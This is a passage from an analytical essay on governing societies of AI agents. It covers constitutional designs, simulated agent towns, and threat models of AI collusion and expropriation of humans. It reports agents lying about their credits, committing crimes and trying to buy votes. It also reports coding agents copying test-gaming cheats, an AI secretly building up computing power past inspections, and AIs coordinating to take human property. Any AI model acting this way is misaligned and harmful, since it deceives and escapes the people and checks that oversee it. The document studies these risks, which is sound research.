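2. A clerk agent publishes evidence about past performance. The agents take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds.
3. Each agent ranks all the proposals. The winner is the one that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons, provided at least 60 per cent of the agents vote.
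4. Software rejects the winning proposal if it breaks the constitution, for example by exceeding the budget.
5. Another clerk fills in a contract template, and software checks that the contract matches what the agents approved.

Agents then bid for the tasks, and software scores each bid. The default score is 0.6 × (reputation × skill match) + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget). If the budget is 100, an established agent with a reputation of 0.8 and a skill match of 1 scores 0.56 when it asks for 80. A newcomer with the same skill match starts with a reputation of 0.5, and scores 0.54 when it asks for 40. The established agent wins despite charging twice as much. The winner does the work and submits a record that it can't change later without detection. Software compares the agent's behaviour with its past behaviour, freezes the task if something looks wrong, and checks the result before payment.

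Humans handle the cases that the software flags. Every agent has a registered owner who has put down a deposit. A panel of at least five people can freeze agents, order penalties against their owners and amend the constitution. Panel members may not judge cases involving agents they are connected to.

The system resembles Madison's less than its name, "Separation of Power", suggests. Software can't be ambitious or take bribes, but it also has no motive to resist a harmful rule that passes the automatic checks. Ruan and Zhang accept that if most agents are hostile and the human panel is corrupt, the software will enforce whatever the agents decide. The clerks are another weak point, because they supply the evidence, run the debates and write the contracts, and Ruan and Zhang simply assume that they are trustworthy.

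They calculate that bribing enough of the panel would cost 67 to 80 per cent of the value of the project at stake, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. But a briber who could capture the whole value would still profit.

The central claim of *AgentCity* is that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners act in good faith, the agents together will do what people want. This seems too optimistic about how people outside the group would fare. Two hundred agents working for 200 suppliers could vote to keep prices high, and every owner might be pleased. To prevent this, the constitution would have to forbid price-fixing and the panel would have to detect it.

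The design is almost entirely untested. Ruan and Zhang report a pilot with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the experiment could be run. Their main experiment, still in progress when they wrote, compares the full design with three weaker versions, using 200 agents over 200 rounds. Fifteen per cent of the agents are hostile from the start. Halfway through, the researchers add 15 more hostile agents and remove 20 of the most reputable. They predict that agents will complete more than 80 per cent of the project's milestones under the full design and fewer than 40 per cent with no rules.

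Even if the experiment succeeded, it would leave much of the design untested. A program with fixed rules stands in for the human panel, so the experiment can't show whether people would judge well or quickly enough. Five of the added agents vote as a bloc, but they submit identical rankings, which makes them as easy as possible to detect.

### A design with sixteen institutions

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026), published the same month, draws on the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these functions into four, which gives sixteen institutions that a society of AI agents should have.

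Parsons ranks institutions rather than setting them against each other as Madison does. Values guide the community's norms, norms limit politics, and politics directs the economy. Ruan puts human values at the top. The design is useful as a checklist of things a constitution might overlook, such as who pays for the courts. It is weaker at dealing with institutions that abuse their position, and Ruan says separate work on incentives is needed to make the institutions withstand hostile agents.

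Ruan used the checklist to assess the network of agents, markets and services that existed in March 2026 around OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents.

| Function | Operating | Some infrastructure only | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Checks on the skills that agents download | Investment; innovation; shared technical standards | None |
| Common goals | Response to software vulnerabilities | Lawmaking | A constitution; a funded administration |
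| Community | Enforcement against harmful skills | Identity and membership standards | Courts; mediation between interests |
| Values | None | Moral discussion among agents | Certification; induction of new agents; protection of core values |

Only three of the sixteen institutions were operating. Lawmaking consisted of an experimental project in which people and agents could vote, with votes weighted by how much of a digital currency they held. Ruan also checked each institution for infrastructure, active procedures, links to other institutions and written principles. Of the 64 possible items, 12 were present, and no institution had links or principles.

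The network could therefore punish without giving anyone a way to appeal. It could automatically hide a skill that looked malicious, but it had no court where the developer could argue that the skill was harmless. The network did need enforcement, because one attack had placed 1,184 malicious skills in its marketplace.

The total of 12 depends on how strictly Ruan scored the evidence, and other reasonable choices give totals between 11 and 19. Ruan gave no points for informal arrangements. Ruan presents the sixteen institutions as a recommendation, and there is no evidence that a society of agents needs all of them.

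### Could AIs check each other but not protect people?

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, argues for spreading power among many AIs. It begins with the danger of trying to build one AI to rule the world. Any country that expected a rival to succeed would have a reason to attack first, even if such an AI were impossible. If someone did succeed, everything would depend on that AI's values, and people have never agreed on values among themselves.

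The chapter's alternative takes the US Constitution as a model. The framers gave officials only the power their jobs required and set institutions against each other. They accepted slower government because their main aim was to prevent tyranny, which didn't require a perfect government. AIs could live under similar arrangements, with strong computer security to stop them from taking things by force. An AI that wanted more resources would then have to trade for them. If each AI was small compared with the rest, it would also want to preserve the system that helped it get what it wanted. The Foresight Institute concludes that people needn't worry much about AIs' goals in such a world.

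Peter McCluskey replied on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that the US system works partly because politicians have limited ability to collude. AIs may be much better at colluding, and could finish a negotiation in seconds that would take people weeks. McCluskey also discusses Yudkowsky's worry that powerful AIs might keep one another in check but still act towards people as a single unchecked government with little need for them. He expects the truth to be somewhere between this worry and the Foresight Institute's hopes, but can't tell which is closer.

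His examples involve groups that differ in their ability to cooperate. Cats have done well at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to neuter cats, through vets and social pressure, and cats can't organise a response. Similarly, chimpanzees gain little from a better balance of power among humans.

In a closer case from American history, Congress passed a law in 1850 that forced free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. The president signed it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1859. Each branch had all the powers Madison wanted it to have to check the others, but enslaved people had no vote, and no branch had enough reason to defend them.

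McCluskey also doubts that a rule against involuntary dealings would settle much. Computers give off heat, and enough of them could warm the Earth until people suffered. It is unclear whether that would count as an involuntary dealing, or who would persuade the AIs that it did.

McCluskey finds more promise in proposals from the researcher Eric Drexler for making collusion difficult. People could have several different AIs propose answers and others criticise them, so that any one critic could expose a deception. They could also give each AI only the information its task requires, and no memory of earlier tasks. McCluskey gives a 50 per cent chance that these methods would give people enough time to find a more stable solution, but he worries that ordinary developers won't bother with them. The methods are also better suited to AIs that answer questions than to the long-running agents a constitution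 would govern, which need memory to do their jobs.

Another remedy is to give people formal power of their own. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a Madisonian balance among AI systems, people, states and companies, in which people could refuse to have AI deployed where they live. AIs would then need human consent for some actions. But Madison said that each branch of government needs defences that match the danger of attack, and a human veto would offer little protection once AIs controlled the power stations and the police.

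### An officeholder that can copy itself

Madison's checks and balances work on people partly because each person is weak alone. A president who wants to seize power needs thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn the other branches. An AI in the same office could staff its departments with copies of itself, which might share its aims and keep its secrets. It could also gain power outside the constitution, using machines that the other branches didn't know about.

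Copies need hardware to run, so copying alone doesn't add to an AI's computing power. A constitution could therefore limit how much computing power each office controls, however many agents it runs, and put a separate office in charge of allocating hardware. The other AIs would have their own reason to enforce the limit, because an AI that broke it could threaten them too.

The other AIs would have to notice in time that one of them was gaining power. Suppose an AI secretly holds 1 per cent of the world's computing power and its share doubles every month. After three months it has 8 per cent, and the others together have more than eleven times as much. After six months it has 64 per cent. Inspections every three months would probably reveal this early enough, but inspections every six months might come too late.

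Inspectors would find extra hardware more easily than better software, and an AI that learned to do ten times as much with the same machines could stay within its hardware limit. Dividing power among AIs therefore looks more workable when their strength depends mainly on hardware than when software is improving quickly.

### Who writes the rules today

AgentCity's agents write rules about tasks, budgets and deadlines, but people write the constitution and the procedures for making rules, which the agents can't change. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this is self-government only in a limited sense. The agents' power resembles that of a town council, which can pass by-laws but can't decide its own powers.

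In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a "constitution" is a set of principles that people write and developers use in training to shape how one model tends to behave. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* contrasts this with rules that limit what agents from many companies can do while they run, whatever their training inclines them to do.

Having people write the constitution helps them keep control, but AIs may obey it less than one they wrote themselves. In Ostrom's experiments, people obeyed rules they had made themselves more than identical rules imposed on them. AI agents may not share this tendency, and researchers have begun to measure how constitutions affect them in simulated societies.

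Who can write common rules also depends on where the agents work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes settings by how much governance the agents share.

| Setting | Who makes the common rules | Which agents the rules bind |
|---|---|---|
| Single organisation | The organisation | All of them |
| Federated | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform they all use | Those of every participant |
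| Open, with voluntary standards (polycentric) | Groups that publish standards or run shared registries | Those whose owners adopt the standards |
| Open, without shared standards | Nobody | None |

A single organisation can easily divide power among its agents by stopping any one of them from both starting and approving an important action, as companies already do with staff. Organisations in a federation can require one another to report incidents and take part in joint tests. In open settings, nobody can order every agent to stop, so an organisation can only treat strangers' agents as possibly hostile and restrict what its own agents may do. The Gradient Institute's consultations in mid-2026 found that companies rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, so most constitutions for agents with different owners are still plans.

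Agents may already be shaping their surroundings without formal power to make rules. Many agents find and use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common system for doing so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of these tools showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. An agent that writes a widely used tool can influence what other agents are able to do without being elected or having its choices subject to court review.

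People still write the main technical standards. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares two groups that do this. One develops ERC-8004, a standard for identifying agents and judging whether to trust them on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can join the discussion, and proposals advance by rough consensus without formal votes. The other develops A2A, a standard for communication between agents. Google started A2A and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, and a committee of eight company representatives has the final say.

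Participation was about equally lopsided in ERC-8004 and A2A. On a scale from 0, where everyone interacts equally, to 1, where a tiny group accounts for almost all interactions, ERC-8004 scored 0.80 and A2A 0.78. The three most active people accounted for 32 per cent of interactions in ERC-8004 and 15 per cent in A2A, though A2A had over ten times as many participants. The groups differed more in what they discussed. Trust and security made up 35 per cent of the ERC-8004 records but only 4 per cent of the A2A records, and A2A participants spent more time on documentation and engineering.

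The comparison covers only public discussions, and only 142 of its 4,323 records come from ERC-8004. Still, it suggests that letting everyone take part does little to divide power if a few people do most of the talking and nobody has the job of opposing them. Wang and Zhang think influence may be harder to challenge in the open group because it rests on reputation rather than a visible, formal office. The ERC-8004 contracts went into use in January 2026, while the standard was still officially a draft.

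## What simulated societies of AI agents have done

AgentCity's main experiment was unfinished when its designers described it, but other researchers have already let AI agents vote, steal and make laws in simulated societies. Such a society may turn violent because its laws are poor or because its agents would break any law. To find out which, researchers have to run the same agents under different rules, and different agents under the same rules. If the outcome depends mainly on the rules, a good constitution could make a safe society out of unreliable AIs, but if it depends mainly on the agents, the form of government matters less than which models take part. In the delegation experiment with thirty agents, two models given the same choices exploited others at different rates, which suggests that the choice of model matters.

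*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early simulation based on Hobbes's political theory, placed agents in a world with food and land, where each agent's main aim was to survive. Every day an agent could farm, trade or attack another agent for its resources. The agents came to accept a sovereign, as Hobbes said people would, but this can't show whether they needed one or were following an idea from their training data. Later researchers gave agents constitutions and votes from the start, and compared different rules or models.

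### The same agents under different rules

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small state with 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The political actors ran on DeepSeek-R1 and the mediator on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The characters had traumas, hidden agendas and moral breaking points. Each simulation lasted ten legislative sessions, with a 40 per cent budget shortfall in the fourth session and a water shortage in the ninth, accompanied by rumours that a council member was diverting supplies to allies.

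The researchers could vary the electoral system, the constitution and the form of debate. The minimal charter had few rules, and they were weakly enforced. Under the alternative charter, politicians were instructed to include minorities, state the trade-offs in their decisions and put public welfare first. Debate was either free or led by the mediator, which looked for compromises.

To measure misconduct, a program searched speeches, bills and media reports for signs of eight kinds of behaviour, such as banning the minority from a debate or suspending civil liberties. It weighted each kind by severity and combined them into a Power-Preservation Index, where a lower score is better.

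| | Minimal charter, free debate | Fuller charter, free debate | Fuller charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The figures are averages over what Srinivasan and Patapati call a small number of runs for each arrangement. They don't give the number.

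The lower scores may mainly show that DeepSeek-R1 follows instructions. The fuller charter was text added to the politicians' prompts, telling them to include minorities, and the index counted phrases about excluding minorities. The differences seem to come from the rules rather than the members, since the same model played the politicians throughout, but the mediator is hard to count as a rule because it brought a different model into the debate. All three arrangements in the table used the same electoral system, so the comparison can't show whether proportional representation would have helped.

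### Five towns with the same laws

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, a 2026 report by the company Emergence AI, describes an experiment that compared different AI models under the same laws. Five simulated towns each began with ten agents and ran for up to 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same roles, such as scientist and conflict mediator, and banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The agents still had tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings. They could pass proposals at the town hall with 70 per cent approval. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

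| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals and votes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 proposals, 27% rejected | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, about 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | A few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes | 0 |

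Emergence AI ran each town several times but does not say how many, and it took its figures from one run per town. It reports that the numbers varied between runs but the general pattern in each town did not. The proposal counts for the Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns come from Gizmodo. The counts of constitutional articles come from the company's technical report (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*).

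The towns had identical laws, so the models must have contributed to their different outcomes. But crime totals are a poor guide to which towns survived. The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day (183 in about four days and 683 in 15), yet all ten Grok agents died and all ten Gemini agents lived. The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but everyone died within a week because the agents didn't do what they needed to survive.

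Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied the published logs and found that the Grok agents also seemed to have died from lack of energy rather than violence. Some agents still had credits they could have spent on recharging. The society's apparent collapse may therefore have been partly a failure to manage a simple resource, which more capable models might avoid.

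The Claude town was peaceful, but its agents rarely disagreed. Emergence AI describes the town's 98 per cent approval rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, which is unsurprising among ten copies of one model. The town's new articles covered subjects such as a tax on inaction and standards for testing claims.

The Claude agents also lied. Agents sometimes announced that they had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent them one, when the town's records showed they had some left. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The Claude town ran for almost four times as long as the Grok town, so both had about one case a day. The Gemini town is a better comparison because it and the Claude town both ran for the full 15 days with ten living agents. The Claude agents kept the rules against theft and violence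 far better than the rule against deception.

Agents in the Grok town often tried to buy votes, making about 25 explicit offers. Across all five towns, however, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades for votes and no completed bribes. In one of the two trades, the agent that was paid publicly rejected the deal and returned the money.

### When models live together

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5-mini agents and two Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model's agents punched, stole or committed arson in the mixed town and in their own town.

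| Model | Share of actions that broke these rules in its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that the Grok agents behaved better because most of their neighbours did. This is plausible, but the roles also differed. Grok played all ten characters in the Grok town but only three in the mixed town, where a Gemini agent played Anchor. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues later built their own version of the Grok town, Anchor committed most of the crimes. But the change in who played Anchor can't explain the whole drop in rule-breaking, because Kade, a risk researcher, broke the rules in 3.6 per cent of its actions when run by Grok and in 0.07 per cent when run by Claude.

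Emergence AI also suggests that the Claude agents learned bad habits from their neighbours. The evidence is thin, because the Claude agents committed only three of these violations in 8,168 actions. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that one Claude agent twice stole credits from an arsonist who had burned its home and the library. The town's police did nothing about crime, so the thefts look more like private punishment than a habit of stealing.

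Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues traced to individual agents. The company's total of 352 crimes is higher, perhaps because it also includes intimidation. According to Huxiu, Flora and Mira had declared themselves romantic partners before the other agents proposed expelling them both. Flora voted against the motion, but Mira voted for it and, in its diary, called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The motion passed by four votes to one. If Mira had voted against it, the motion would have had 60 per cent support and failed.

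Crime in the mixed town levelled off once seven agents were gone, including the two main offenders, Flora and Mira. Akkil and colleagues suggest the agents may have learned restraint, but the loss of Flora and Mira is a simpler explanation. Voting eventually removed both offenders, but only because one of them helped.

### Blocking crimes and punishing them

The towns had a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but reporting a crime had no effect. Hyland-Wood and colleagues added enforcement to their version of the Grok town and planned 79 runs in advance, all with a newer Grok model. They had a stake in the result because they had designed the enforcement system, but they published every run.

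When the software refused every attempted crime, no crimes took place, but the agents didn't become more law-abiding. The software refused 124 attempts in the first eight runs of this kind. In one of those runs only three agents survived, because the others ran out of energy. Another version allowed a limited number of each crime, and agents in one run used up the allowance for intimidation and then began punching. Rules built into the software can therefore prevent or limit the acts they cover, but agents may turn to acts they don't cover.

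Punishment after the crime worked much less well. In one study, an agent named Anchor committed 233 of 272 crimes and received 54 of 57 punishments. Punished offenders typically committed another crime within a simulated hour. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict.

Agents could also expect to gain from crime. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, which raised an agent's wages, while an offender lost 210 points if a report was proven. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 points even if every report led to punishment. Heavier penalties might have deterred some agents, and those other than Anchor did commit fewer crimes when reports were certain to be proven. The experiment therefore suggests that punishment does little to deter an agent whose instructions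 make conflict a goal, but it doesn't show that AIs in general ignore punishment.

The researchers then divided the agents among three organisations and put one organisation in charge of enforcement. When this organisation was honest, there was no crime. When the researchers programmed it to cheat, its agents committed 71 crimes, and it dismissed all 42 complaints about them and upheld 55 false reports against innocent agents from the other organisations.

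More surprisingly, the other agents kept filing complaints, fought back no more than they had under an honest enforcer, and never proposed expelling an agent from the cheating organisation. Madison relied on people in one office to resist abuses by another, which these agents barely did. The runs lasted only two simulated days, so more capable models with longer to learn might behave differently.

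### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied rule-breaking in ordinary programming work. Agents received problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They were instructed not to get around any test and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

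OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. All the agents had the same written rule, but they had different evidence of how the system would respond if they broke it.

In another comparison, Vaid told agents working alone, with nobody else's work to copy, that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a similar position who weren't told this. Agents seem to have taken the statement as permission to break the rule.

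Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. A teammate's cheat gives other agents a working method and apparent permission to use it. A rejection removes only the permission, so they can still copy the method.

The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so choosing a particular developer's models doesn't guarantee honesty.

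To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 Luna agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Among the remaining agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. The share that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. But on a second programming problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

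When the planted honest agents warned others about the faulty test, cheating reached 12 per cent after three rounds instead of 30 per cent. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In teams that received a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted.

### Written rules and built-in rules

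*Artificial Institutions* (2026) uses simulated markets to compare the effect of changing the rules, as *Democracy-in-Silico* did, with the effect of changing the models, as Emergence AI did. With the same agents and payoffs, changing the trading rules altered the results about as much as a large change in model family. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) applies a similar design to government. It pairs several models with communist, socialist and federal systems, and uses a separate model to score the transcripts for corruption.

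Rules and members both matter, but their relative importance depends on the kind of rule. Trading rules and a block on stealing are built into the program, so agents can't break them. An unenforced ban on theft is what Madison called a "parchment barrier", a limit that exists only in writing, and its effect depends on the agents. Under the same ban, Claude agents were peaceful and Gemini agents committed 683 crimes.

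It would therefore be safer to enforce rules in software wherever possible. A program can easily stop an agent from taking more than its share of a data centre, but it is much harder to write one that recognises a false emergency or a misleading speech. A society of AIs would still need judges for those cases, and the judges' honesty would depend partly on which models were chosen.

### A village of 239 agents

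A more realistic setting is a community whose agents have real owners. Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, ran from 30 May to 27 June 2026 and offered its residents personal AI agents. In all, 239 agents took part. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, a report by one of the organisers, says the agents recommended events, booked places and negotiated introductions. They identified 9,688 possible connections between people and suggested 572, of which 147 led to a conversation.

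One resident built a public forum where the agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a charter for their community. The charter was closer to a discussion document than a working constitution, because the agents did not control the resources a government would need. People ran the software, supplied the computing credits and could change what their agents did.

The agents had more influence over money. Residents created 82 AI representatives, each with a written set of values, to judge 35 proposals for a community fund. The representatives estimated how much good each extra dollar would do, and a program combined their estimates to make ten funding decisions of $1,000 each. The funded projects included a sauna, material for 3D printers and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. The residents did not confirm the final allocation. One said their representative had voted much as they would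 have, while another had to correct a vote.

Some of the problems were familiar from theory. Huxiu reports that two apparently separate agents replied to the same forum proposal from a single account, a small version of a Sybil attack. Agents serving different owners also used up the village's shared computing credits, much like the three agents competing for a data centre. Cosmos Institute concludes that agents can each be loyal to their owners and still cause trouble for the community.

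The village had no comparison group, so there is no way to separate the effect of its rules from that of its members. Its residents were also unusually keen to experiment with technology, and most had no reason to use their agents against one another.

### How much the simulations can show

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) is the most thorough check on this kind of research. Its September 2026 version audits 576 simulations from 350 papers. Given the instructions for each simulation, six leading models correctly identified its purpose 65.2 per cent of the time. They also classified 50.6 per cent of the instructions as steering agents towards a particular result, though these classifications agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

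*The PIMMUR Principles* then repeated five published experiments with such faults removed. In a simulation of fake news, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent when they were no longer told to show confirmation bias. Another experiment had seemed to confirm a theory that friends tend to share enemies. Groups of three agents fitted the theory 61 per cent of the time when they could see who liked whom, but 34 per cent when they had to work it out from conversation. In the first version, agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. One result survived the changes. A few agents in a growing social network still collected far more friends than the rest.

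The risk of guessing was greatest in familiar games. The audit found it in more than four-fifths of simulations of strategic games and social dilemmas, but in few of the open-ended societies, of which it examined only a small number. The risk may therefore be lower in Emergence AI's towns than in an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma.

Role-play is a larger concern for the towns and for *Democracy-in-Silico*, in which a legislator threatened to "gut your districts' projects" unless colleagues passed a bill. The model was playing a character with a traumatic past and a hidden agenda, so the threat shows little about what it would do without that role. Such behaviour still matters, because an owner could give a real agent a hostile character, and the agents it dealt with would suffer the same harm whether or not it was playing a part.

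Single runs can be very misleading. In five runs of the rebuilt Grok town with the same rules and characters, the agents committed 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares this sensitivity to the butterfly effect, because small design choices can grow into large differences. Vaid's results are more reliable than those from the towns because they come from 17 experiments planned in advance, most of which changed one detail at a time.

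The stakes in these societies are also artificial. When an agent dies in a simulated town, neither it nor its owner loses anything outside the town. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, crime in Emergence AI's towns earned the criminal nothing of value. In their own version, they raised the reward until agents committed at least ten crimes a day. Their results can show what reduces crime in that town, but not how much crime to expect among agents outside a simulation. Agents might behave better if real people could be hurt, or worse if there were something worth stealing.

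Finally, language models learn from human writing, which is full of wars, elections and strong rulers, so an agent may copy a historical pattern without the reasons that produced it. Models also don't reliably reproduce what they know about people. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that models could often judge which way a social effect would go but failed to reproduce it in a simulation, especially when the effect depended on a long chain of causes.

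This makes *Artificial Leviathan* hard to interpret. Its agents may have accepted a sovereign for Hobbes's reasons, or because they were continuing a familiar story. Either could lead real AIs to set up a central authority. But an agent too strong for the others to threaten would have no Hobbesian reason to submit, though it might still do so if it were following a familiar story. Researchers could test which explanation is right by making one agent invulnerable and seeing whether it still gives up its power.

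## What each order would mean for people

An order that keeps the peace among AIs may do nothing for those with little power inside it. For example, two AIs that draw cooling water from the same river could agree to take half each, have a third AI read the meters, and have no further disputes. Farmers downstream who relied on that water would lose their crops, even though both AIs had kept to the agreement. Conversely, AIs could fight over markets for years while all of them respected people's homes and savings.

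### Why AIs might leave people out

In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could have a working rule of law that gave people no protection. They aren't sure that several AIs of similar strength will exist, but they suppose it for the sake of argument and reason roughly as follows:

1. People would have little to trade and could not put up much of a fight. To minds that think so much faster, they would be like statues.
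2. AIs could come to trust each other by inspecting each other's minds, by making their own minds easier to read, or by building a joint successor.
3. People could not join such agreements, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.
4. An AI that robbed people would not lose the trust of other AIs. Nobody takes a farmer for a thief because he collects eggs from a hen.
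5. AIs could therefore respect one another's property and still take what people own.

Yudkowsky and Soares add a thought experiment about a city that ordinary mice govern by law. The mice own most of the property and make decisions by running over a board with options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how this arrangement would end, but they expect the city's human residents to gain almost all the power.

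This argument depends largely on whether AIs can read each other's minds. If they can, an AI could see that another would rob a person but never an AI, and so would have no reason to worry. If they can't, they have to judge each other by past behaviour, and an AI that robs people looks more likely to rob other AIs too.

The animal comparisons are less convincing. Unlike hens, people own property and sign contracts, and they wrote the laws under which AIs will begin. The mice example does show that a law won't last if everyone able to enforce it would gain by ignoring it. But the mice could lose power without losing everything, since they might live on as pets.

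Yudkowsky and Soares allow for that possibility. On another page of their supplement, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say that AIs that coordinate will leave nothing for humans "unless one of them already cares about us". *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the example of horses, which survived the loss of most of their economic usefulness because some people like having them around. An AI would have to prefer having people around to whatever it could make from the same materials, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

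### The division of Africa

Advanced societies have sometimes met less advanced ones, killed their people and taken their possessions. Daniel Kokotajlo raises such cases as a warning about AI, according to the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026).

European states took most of Africa while they were rivals in Europe. Germany had defeated France in 1871 and seized part of its territory, and Britain and France came close to war over a fort on the Nile in 1898. Yet no two great powers fought each other over African land before 1914. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, fourteen states, none of them African, agreed that anyone claiming a stretch of African coast had to notify the others and maintain some authority there. By 1914 Europeans ruled about nine-tenths of the continent.

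Some African rulers did sign treaties, but they could not always check what they were signing. In 1888 Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, granted mining rights to the businessman Cecil Rhodes's agents, who had promised orally that no more than ten white men would come to dig. The written agreement left out the promise, and in 1890 hundreds of settlers and armed police arrived. People would be in a similar position if they approved a joint successor whose design they couldn't understand.

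Ethiopia did better. It bought rifles from several competing European states, defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent for another forty years. Rivalry among the powers helped a weaker country that could already fight for itself.

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that people exaggerate how much conquerors took. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, after British rule had ended. Assadi also told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to run. That reason is less reassuring than the outcome, since AIs may not need human go-betweens.

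Assadi finds Tasmania the closest case to what pessimists fear. Its people had lived in isolation for about 12,000 years when Europeans arrived around 1800, and they had no government the settlers could negotiate with. Settlers killed many of them and the authorities sent the survivors to a penal settlement, though the Tasmanians have descendants today. Assadi concludes that the danger is greatest if a separate and much stronger society of AIs appears suddenly. He expects AIs to develop gradually inside human companies and legal systems, which he thinks would be much safer.

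### Could AIs afford to split the law?

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares people in a world of very capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees no longer sell their skills, so they care mainly that the locals respect their property. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings if robots used the same law with people as among themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have one law for each other and a different one, or none, for people. Much of the disagreement is over how hard it would be to split the law this way.

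*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives two reasons why robbing a weak minority could be hard. Law works when the members of a large group commit themselves to defending whoever is under attack. Would-be robbers therefore have to secretly win over members who hold most of the group's power, and anyone they approach might report them. A successful robbery would also set a precedent, so many of the robbers would have to fear being in the next minority. Both obstacles could apply to AIs, because neither depends on kindness.

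Assadi uses Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly a trillion dollars, to illustrate the fear of precedent. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take that property, and they would win if it came to war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards.

Suppose AIs own 90 per cent of the world's wealth and people own 10. If the AIs take everything, their total rises from 90 to 100, but each AI then has a probability *q* of losing its whole share in a later round. An AI that cares only about its average wealth gains from the robbery if 100(1 − *q*) is more than 90, so any *q* above 10 per cent deters it. If people own only 1 per cent, any *q* above 1 per cent deters it. So people would be safer owning a small share than a large one, provided AIs saw the robbery as a threat to themselves.

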